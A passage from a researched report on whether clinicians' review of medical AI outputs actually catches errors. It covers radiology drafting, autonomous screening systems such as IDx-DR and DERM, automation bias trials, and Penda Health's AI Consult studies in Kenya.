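| *NV-Reason-CT* | 26.25 minutes | 13.13 minutes | Accuracy needs separate evaluation |

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that editing AI drafts can be faster without making reports worse. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. But the researchers didn't assign the drafts at random, and the reviewers agreed only moderately, which makes small differences harder to detect.

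The higher scores in the Chinese results were for the juniors' reports before the senior radiologist corrected them, so they don't establish that patients received better final reports. However, they suggest that a draft can give the senior radiologist a better starting point.

AI drafts may also help radiologists find more abnormalities. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which AI drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity for widening of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

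Radiologists can report faster by typing less or by looking less carefully. Only the second puts the patient at risk, because it removes the independent reading that is the reason for involving a specialist. Total reporting time doesn't show which of the two happened.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a small pilot outside radiology in which three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They didn't report a significant saving in time, because they remained responsible for the result and still had to verify the whole draft.

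In Singapore, by contrast, the biggest saving came on X-rays in the normal category, where the median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. Reading that fast isn't necessarily careless. In a study of 18,680 chest X-rays described in the same systematic review, radiologists spent an average of 13.1 seconds on AI-negative images without AI and 10.8 seconds with it. The saving may be smaller in ordinary work, though, because the Singapore radiologists were rereading X-rays they had reported at least four weeks earlier, and two different systems recorded the times.

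As drafts improve, it also gets harder to tell what the specialist adds. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, another systematic review, describes a chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of unedited AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' had missed something. Although these rates are similar, the AI and the radiologist may miss different things, so the specialist can still be useful. But to correct the AI's misses, the radiologist has to notice what the draft left out.

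### Too few specialists, and too long a wait

Requiring a specialist to review every result is much harder in countries with few specialists. Bai and colleagues cite figures of 97.9 radiologists per million people in high-income countries and 1.9 in low-income countries. If only a radiologist could release a report in low-income countries, many patients would not get one in time. Review by a non-specialist using AI might be safer for them than a long wait, even if a radiologist would do better.

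Delays also harm patients in well-staffed hospitals. Huang and colleagues describe an emergency department that sent a patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung. A senior radiologist spotted it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. In another case, the clinical team recognised a collapsed lung only after the patient's oxygen level fell, 11 hours after the X-ray. The AI had identified both, but it was running silently, so nobody received its alerts.

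The first case supports both sides, since the specialist caught the error, but only after the patient had left. Across the trial, the AI's flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified clinicians after a median of 24.5 minutes. Sending the flags directly to the ward would have saved time, but 22 of the 78 flags were false alarms.

The college's preferred approach would send all 78 to a radiologist first. That adds about one urgent reading a day across the whole health system, which seems like little extra work for filtering out the false alarms. The approach works only if a radiologist can look within minutes. At night in a small hospital, the emergency doctor may have to act on the flag and get the radiologist's opinion afterwards.

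Faster specialist review doesn't always lead to faster treatment. In the LungIMPACT trial, earlier reports didn't significantly speed up cancer diagnosis. According to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the trial tested only the effect of prioritisation. If the main delay is the wait for a CT scan or a clinic appointment, skipping the radiologist will do little to shorten it.

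### Patients the AI has cleared

Chest physicians can't correct a false negative if the patient is never referred to them. This is a serious objection to relying on the treating specialist alone. It is a weaker objection to relying on the reporting specialist, provided a radiologist still reads every image, including those the AI has cleared.

A hospital that can't have a specialist read every image could ask one to review a random sample of the AI's negative results. The Royal College of Radiologists already calls for hospitals to track the accuracy of AI after they start using it, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI outputs with data from radiology reports, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. Such comparisons can reveal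 missed disease only if a radiologist has reported some of the images the AI cleared.

The Greater Manchester figures give an idea of what a sample could achieve. With the settings that the clinicians chose, the software would clear 10,815 X-rays, including the 6 with a missed cancer, or about 1 in 1,800. A radiologist who read a random 10% of them would read about 1,080 X-rays and could expect to come across 0.6 missed cancers. The chance that the sample would contain none at all is:

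0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, the radiologist would have to read about 39% of the cleared X-rays, and would still have to recognise the cancer. A small sample is therefore a poor way to protect individual patients, but it is more useful for detecting a serious failure of the software. If an update or a new X-ray machine caused the AI to miss 60 cancers instead of 6, a 10% sample would contain about six of them, enough to prompt an investigation. A hospital could probably find more missed cancers for the same effort by concentrating on heavy smokers and on X-rays that the AI only narrowly classed as normal. It could also review a smaller random sample to estimate how often the AI misses disease overall.

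## The case against relying on a clinician's sign-off

A GP who knows the patient or a radiologist who knows the image can protect the patient from an AI's mistake only by noticing it and acting on it. Some critics doubt that busy clinicians do this often enough to be relied on. They would keep clinicians in charge of decisions about patients but want safety to come mainly from testing, design and monitoring. Others would let software act alone on narrow tasks where it has proved reliable, and hold its maker responsible for the results.

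### The cost of overruling the software

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and thinks a nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the choice not to do a biopsy. If the nodule then turns out to be cancer, the delay harms the patient and the endocrinologist may be liable.

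The endocrinologist in this example has examined the patient and reached an independent opinion, as supporters of specialist review ask. However, acting on that opinion takes more work and carries more personal risk than going along with the software. A needless biopsy also does harm, but a doctor who orders one after an AI warning can easily defend it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly warn that clinicians may be reduced to giving the AI's advice a "sense check" while still carrying the legal blame.

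The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often doctors give in. The Singapore radiologists removed at least one AI finding from nearly half of their X-rays, which suggests that specialists will overrule software when it's easy to do so. But they were rereading old X-rays and didn't have to explain anything to a patient when they rejected a finding.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also object to this recommendation, because they think it depends on a fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and reliably correct complex software at the same time. The software may be a regulated radiology device, or it may be a risk score that a hospital built itself and no regulator has examined. For a risk score like that, the clinician's check may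 be the only one.

*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review that summarises the BMJ article, gives three reasons a clinician's sign-off may fail as a check. Clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day and can't examine every output closely. Most lack the technical or statistical training to understand how the software works. Generative AI can also produce fluent explanations that make a factual error harder to spot.

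According to the review, the alternative in the BMJ article is a wider system of governance. Committees from several professions would oversee the AI, and hospitals would audit it continually. Clinicians would help design it so that it fits their work and its results are easier to verify. Clear rules on accountability would prevent legal liability from falling solely on the doctor using it. Clinicians would still make decisions about patients, but a hospital could no longer treat their approval as proof that the software was safe.

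### Why the clinician's check can't make up for weak software

A clinician's review can be useful even when it is unreliable. The physicians who oversaw g-AMIE's cases seldom improved its diagnoses, but they reliably removed fabricated details. The danger comes when a maker or regulator accepts weaker software because a clinician will review it.

Suppose that software misses 10 of every 100 cancers and the reviewing clinician catches 30% of those, leaving seven undetected. Now suppose that a regulator allows a version that misses 20 because a clinician will check it. If the clinician catches the same share, 14 cancers remain undetected, four more than if the better software were used without review. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether regulators treat review as an extra protection or as a reason to accept worse software.

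Makers rarely measure what the reviewing clinician adds before they sell a device. The bladder cancer review cites an analysis of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices, which found that 5% had undergone prospective testing and 8% had been evaluated with a human in the loop. For most of these devices, the maker had not tested the clinician and software together, although patients would depend on both.

### Price on rushed clinics

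Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reaches a similar conclusion from how health systems divide the work of governing AI. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) describes checks at three levels. National bodies such as the FDA can assess a product, a hospital can test whether it works locally, and the clinician is supposed to make sure it's safe and effective for the individual patient. Price argues that too much of the work falls to clinicians, who are poorly prepared for it.

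The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor at one of the other hospitals would have seen some wrong answers among many right ones, and would have found it hard to tell from individual patients whether these were ordinary mistakes or a sign that the software didn't work there. Someone comparing hundreds of results could have told the difference.

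The clinician may also lack basic information about how the software was tested. Price notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. A doctor using one of the others couldn't know whether it had been tested on people like their patient.

Price told Michigan Law, his school's news service, that many clinicians also lack the time to double-check AI output, and that automation bias makes them less effective at it. Time pressure is worst in hospitals with little money, which are also the least able to test software before they use it and so depend more on their clinicians to find its faults.

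For the short term, Price proposes giving clinicians narrower and clearer roles. A hospital might ask a doctor to explain an AI result kindly to the patient, or to verify that the result is accurate, but it should decide which it wants and provide the time and training to do it. It should also monitor how well the clinician and the software perform together.

In the longer term, Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to test AI with very little clinical oversight, as if it were going to a clinic with no experts. Specialists could then audit random samples of its work after release. This brings him close to the supporters of autonomous AI, although his proposal is meant to find out which systems can manage without a clinician and doesn't assume that most can.

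Monitoring has its own problems because mistakes often go unnoticed, as Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*. A hospital might report a specific injury clearly linked to AI, but poorer performance in one group of patients doesn't fit the usual reporting systems. Even a hospital that notices such a pattern has no obvious way to tell others.

### What would make the check worth having

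Several other authors think that a clinician's review can work under the right conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that says the reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and carry on safely if the system stops working.

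A clinician can sign off on an AI's finding without meeting all the conditions. An emergency doctor with an AI-marked X-ray usually has the authority to disagree and can examine the patient again, but may not know which fractures the software tends to miss and may have a full waiting room. A radiologist who edits AI-drafted reports all day has the skill and the image, but may be under pressure to report faster.

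HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) describes an argument in The Lancet by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to a cursory approval. They call such oversight symbolic rather than substantive.

Researchers also disagree on the remedy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that the included studies didn't treat human oversight as sufficient by itself. The most common proposal, in 24 of 140 studies, was to make the AI's reasoning easier for clinicians to see. Only six proposed ongoing monitoring for a decline in performance. This emphasis on explanation is a little surprising, since Price cites research in which clinicians often failed to recognise flawed models even with tools meant to explain them.

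The gastroenterology review describes an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the gut with a camera) necessary. This preference is a reason to keep clinicians involved, but it doesn't make their review better at catching errors.

### How software can act without case review

Price gives a practical reason for wanting some AI to work alone. A tool that can do part of an ophthalmologist's job could help people who have no ophthalmologist nearby, but not if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

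There is also some evidence that adding a clinician can worsen a good AI system's results. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI, but cautions that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* makes the commercial case for autonomy. Hardian, a consultancy that advises makers of medical software, argues that these makers have come to use the clinician to pass risk on to users and to keep their products in a lower regulatory class. Makers often don't specify whether clinicians may rely on the AI's answer or must first reach their own. Where the evidence is strong enough, Hardian wants makers to claim openly that clinicians can rely on their products. It has an interest in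 the argument, because makers may need a consultancy's help to meet the higher standard for that claim.

Software that acts without a clinician's sign-off needs protections that don't depend on a clinician reading every case. The maker can limit its intended use to one question about a defined group of patients, which makes its error rate on that question measurable. The software can reject a blurred or badly lit image and prompt the user for another. When a case is too uncertain, it can give no answer and refer the patient to a clinician. Fixed rules can link each possible answer to an action, such as referral to a specialist or another test in a year. After release, clinicians can audit a sample of the results.

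Hardian's main example is a product from its client Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays and removes them from the radiologists' list. Radiologists still read the rest, and people regularly audit a sample of the software's reports. Jia, Evans and Porter propose a similar division of work. But a small audit does little to protect individual patients, as the Greater Manchester figures showed.

### Diabetic eye screening

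The best-known autonomous diagnostic system, IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the back of the eye and may cause blindness. The disease often has no symptoms until it is advanced, so people with diabetes need regular screening. In 2018, the FDA authorised the system to screen for it without a specialist interpreting the images.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours of training. The software flagged pictures that weren't good enough so that staff could retake them.

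Experienced photographers also took more detailed images of each participant. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded these images without seeing the software's answer, and their grades were treated as correct. The trial therefore compared the software with a stricter examination than most patients would receive, rather than with the opinion of whichever doctor was available.

The researchers set the pass marks in advance, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected more-than-mild disease with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. It produced an answer for 96.1% of the people whose eyes the reading centre could grade.

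To get a sense of what this means in a clinic, suppose that 1,000 people receive a result and that 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. The software would flag 87 of those 100 and miss 13. It would also flag about 84 of the 900 people without it. The share of flagged people who have the disease would be:

87 ÷ (87 + 84) ≈ 51%

About half the referrals would be unnecessary, and about 1 in 64 people with a clear result would have disease the software missed.

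The result goes back to the primary care clinic, which refers patients who test positive to an eye specialist. The specialist examines them before deciding on any treatment. Patients who test negative are screened again in 12 months, so a false negative may go uncorrected until then. That delay is easier to accept for retinopathy than for a fast-growing cancer, because retinopathy usually develops slowly.

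The trial is strong evidence that the software can make its one diagnosis in the kind of clinic it was designed for. The trial did not track whether fewer patients lost their sight. Abràmoff founded the company that made the system and funded the trial. The company has since said it accepts responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors, which gives it a direct reason to keep the error rate down.

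### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) applies a similar approach to skin cancer. A GP refers a patient with a suspicious mole or other lesion, and staff photograph it through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. Lesions that DERM classifies as suspicious go to a dermatologist, as do any it isn't designed to assess, such as those under a nail. A hospital can discharge patients whose lesions DERM classifies as benign.

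At first, NHS dermatologists reviewed the photographs of these apparently benign lesions before the patients were discharged. Some hospitals have since dropped this review for eligible patients, which made DERM autonomous for the people it cleared. In 2025 its maker, the British company Skin Analytics, obtained European certification for use without a clinician's review, with DERM in Class III, the highest-risk class of medical device. Hardian cites the company as proof that a maker can claim clinicians may rely on its product directly.

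NICE gave DERM conditional approval in 2025. The NHS may use it for adults whom a GP has referred for urgent assessment of possible skin cancer, while the company and hospitals collect more evidence. One gap in the evidence is DERM's accuracy for people with black or brown skin, who were poorly represented in the studies.

Removing the dermatologist's second look makes some of this evidence harder to collect. When a dermatologist suspects cancer, a biopsy usually shows whether the suspicion was right, but nobody biopsies a lesion that looks harmless. If DERM wrongly clears a melanoma, doctors may only find out when the patient returns with a larger one, perhaps to another hospital. A second look would not catch every such case, but it would produce an immediate record of disagreements. Hospitals that give it up need to follow the patients they discharge, or at least send a random sample of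 them to a dermatologist.

### Renewing prescriptions and adjusting insulin

Two recent US projects delegate treatment to AI after a clinician has identified the illness and chosen the drug, so neither tests autonomous diagnosis.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for long-term conditions. The pilot excludes controlled drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine as a test the software must pass before it may continue without their review.

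UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared its software, which it describes as the first cleared medical device to use large language models that communicate with patients. In the company's example, the software detects that a patient's blood sugar is drifting, adjusts the insulin dose within limits a physician has approved, and arranges a follow-up test. The physician does not approve each dose change, so this would be bounded delegated action, or A3, on Liu and Liu's scale. The description comes from a press release, and UpDoc gives no figures on safety or on how often the software gets a dose wrong.

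### Who sets the threshold?

The main reply to the case for autonomy is that autonomous software still depends on human judgement. Someone has to decide how many cases of disease the software may miss in exchange for fewer false alarms, and that decision applies to every patient.

The Greater Manchester chest X-ray software shows how much can depend on it. Using the study's assumption of 138 detectable cancers among 13,802 X-rays, the choice of which findings to flag would have these effects:

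| Findings on the list | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 13 | 1,366 |
| 32 (the panel's choice) | 6 | 2,855 |
| 41 | 4 | 5,097 |

Reporters still read all of these X-rays, so a cancer the software fails to flag in Manchester can still be caught. If the software cleared X-rays by itself, cutting its list from 41 findings to 18 would leave nine more cancers undetected, and no clinician would have made a decision about those nine patients. A hospital with too few radiologists would have a reason to prefer the shorter list.

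A panel that sets the threshold in advance can discuss it openly, test it on thousands of cases and apply it the same way at any hour. A tired radiologist also has a threshold, but nobody knows exactly what it is. However, the panel can't adjust its decision for a patient whose history makes cancer much more likely unless it has written a rule for such patients.

We also can't learn much about open-ended diagnosis from the successes so far. The eye screening software answers one question about people known to have diabetes, and the image contains the answer. It doesn't look for glaucoma or a tumour in the eye, and a patient could mistake a clear result for a full eye examination. A system that interviews patients with any complaint can't have a single sensitivity or a short list of permitted answers. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for about half of AMIE's clinic patients, so deciding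 whether the system was wrong was partly a matter of judgement.

*Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* makes a similar distinction for treatment. Patients already use some fixed-protocol digital therapies with little clinical monitoring, including one for symptoms of depression. But the article argues that open-ended generative systems should stay within clinician-managed care for now.

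Refusing uncertain cases is especially hard to carry over from eye screening to patient interviews. An eye screening system can reject a poor photograph, but an interviewing system may not detect that it has failed to ask an important question. AMIE's confidence poorly predicted whether it was right, so sending only its uncertain cases to a doctor would leave some of its mistakes unreviewed.

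## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

A clinician who reviews an AI diagnosis can make two errors: accepting a wrong diagnosis or rejecting a correct one. Many studies report only how often clinicians ended up with the correct diagnosis, which does not distinguish between the two errors.

### Advice with planted errors

The most direct test is to plant errors in the AI's advice and see what doctors do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations,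 and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed advice. ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

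These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with correct advice. If physicians in that group did as well on those cases as the error-free group did, their accuracy on the cases with planted errors was about:

(2 × 76.1%) − 90.5% ≈ 62%

That is only a rough estimate. The trial was small, with results for 44 participants (its registration, *Trust or Verify*, lists 50). It also had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they do worse with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

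In the Spanish study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, but in some consultations the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't.

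Much of the agreement would probably have happened anyway, because a difficult case can mislead a doctor and a language model in the same way. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points looks like automation bias, although the study was too small to rule out chance. One author was affiliated with the assistant's maker, and the cases were deliberately hard. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without.

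Whether the AI caused a doctor's mistake matters for research on automation bias, but it matters less to a hospital that relies on sign-off, because the error gets through either way. A reviewer who tends to be wrong about the same patients as the software is a poor check on it, even if they judge each case independently.

Doctors accepted wrong computer readings before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

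In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers this experiment suggestive but not conclusive because it was a simulation. Later trials with language models also suggest that wrong AI advice reduces clinicians' accuracy, though by less.

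### Right advice that doctors reject

A US trial drew attention to the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts.

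Physicians would therefore have done better by copying GPT-4's answers. It isn't clear from the scores whether the physicians in the trial rejected good answers, asked poor questions or hardly used the model. Later trials have had more favourable results for physicians working with a model. Cusacovich and colleagues cite one that found a modest improvement in decisions about patient care, and other work suggesting that the gains depend on training or on a structured way of working with the model.

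Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its errors, in one of three forms. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation accompanying the diagnosis was right or wrong.

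| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong | Gave a different diagnosis when GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% | 10% to 19% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 63% to 80% | 12% to 25% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 6% to 9% |

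Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group's, and they rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists.

A worked example shows how both can be true. In 100 cases with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 would be right in 80. The radiologists would reject about 14 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, but also 5 to 7 of the 80 right ones. If they had found the right diagnosis in all 14 cases, they would have finished well ahead of GPT-4. They finished behind it, so they can have found it in at most about half of them, which suggests that it was easier to notice GPT-4's errors than to work out what the patient had.

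In a hospital, noticing a possible error may be enough, because a radiologist who doubts the AI's answer can order another scan or ask a colleague. The radiologists in the experiment could only type a different answer.

Clinician review is less likely to improve accuracy as the AI gets better. If GPT-4 were right in 95 of 100 cases and radiologists still rejected 6% to 9% of its correct diagnoses, they would introduce about six to nine errors and could correct at most five. Review would then lower accuracy unless radiologists overrode the AI less often, but trusting it more would make its remaining errors harder to catch.

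### AI Consult, where the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, reverses the usual order by having clinicians make the diagnosis and a language model check it for mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record. Each time the clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends it to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but they don't have to change anything.

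*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Calculated from the paper's other figures, the diagnostic error rate was about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

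The tool had little effect at first. During the first month, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda's managers thought most of the alerts were sound. They began coaching clinicians, appointed an enthusiast in each clinic and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Penda had also made the software faster, so these steps may not explain the whole drop. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved and then got worse again.

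The alerts often disagreed with the raters' judgments. The raters found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the final alert on the diagnosis was red and 20.5% of those where it was green. A green alert therefore did not guarantee a correct diagnosis, and a clinician who overrode a red one was often right by the raters' standard. However, pairs of raters agreed only slightly more often than chance about which visits contained an error, so some of the disagreement between alerts and raters is noise.

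The results have other weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, recruited the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. Penda phoned patients eight days later. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were no better, a difference that could be due to chance.

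*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial of AI Consult's effect on patients' health. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

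Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so a trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit. Experts again rated the notes of officers with AI Consult more highly, and were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis appropriate. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if the tool had not warned her. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

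The trial also provides some of the best evidence on rejected advice in real clinics. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and 40 neutral. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Only 82 alerts were rated bad or neutral, so at least 150 of the 232 that officers ignored were sound. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases, so it must have faulted many of the partial responses as well.

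The officers may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Still, these results suggest that ignoring correct outputs is a danger too, not only accepting wrong ones. Because a clinical officer commits to a diagnosis before the AI comments, the AI is less likely to mislead the officer, but the officer may also be slower to accept a correction.

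### What makes errors easier to catch

An explanation helps if the doctor can check it. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians judged why patients had acute respiratory failure. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. A deliberately biased AI cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 when it highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. The difference could have been due to chance. Highlighting part of a lung shows the doctor where to look but gives no reason. Step-by-step reasoning includes claims about the patient, such as the position of a mass, that the doctor can check against the image.

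Spitzer and colleagues believe this is why their radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. They think a list of five diagnoses has the opposite effect, because it seems complete and discourages doctors from looking beyond it. Their evidence is weaker than the table suggests, though. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and those cases differed between groups, so some groups may have seen more convincing errors. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Explanations also sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

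Researchers disagree about whether the doctor should see the AI's answer first. Sánchez favours doctors forming their own hypotheses before they consult it, but presents this as an untested idea. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones barely helped. The two positions are compatible if early suggestions have more influence, whether they are right or wrong. In that case, having doctors read the image first would reduce both the harm from a poor AI and the benefit of a good one. A hospital can record the doctor's opinion before and after seeing the AI's answer, which at least shows how often the AI changed the doctor's mind.

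A check can also come too late to be useful. Penda initially considered running AI Consult when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take back. The endocrinologist had a more serious version of this problem with the thyroid nodule.

Experience offers some protection against the AI's errors, but not enough to rely on. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were still wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The medical education review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Both findings support having specialists review images, but they are weaker evidence about a doctor who can examine the patient.

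A reliable warning about the particular case could help any reviewer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

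That result is encouraging for such a simple addition to the screen. But physicians were relying partly on other AI models to catch the errors. If all of those models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the physician would see a green light on a wrong diagnosis. The trial tested the two cues together, so nobody can tell whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. The model's own confidence may be a poor substitute for these cues, as AMIE's was in the Boston clinic.

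Time pressure and rare errors may matter more than any of this, and the trials here hardly address them. None compared hurried doctors with unhurried ones. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit, and the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, but the Singapore radiologists spent 12 seconds on a typical normal X-ray.

Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they should be in practice. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms and for half of the cases given to the misled physicians in Pakistan. In Greater Manchester, only about 1 in 1,800 of the cleared X-rays would contain a missed cancer.

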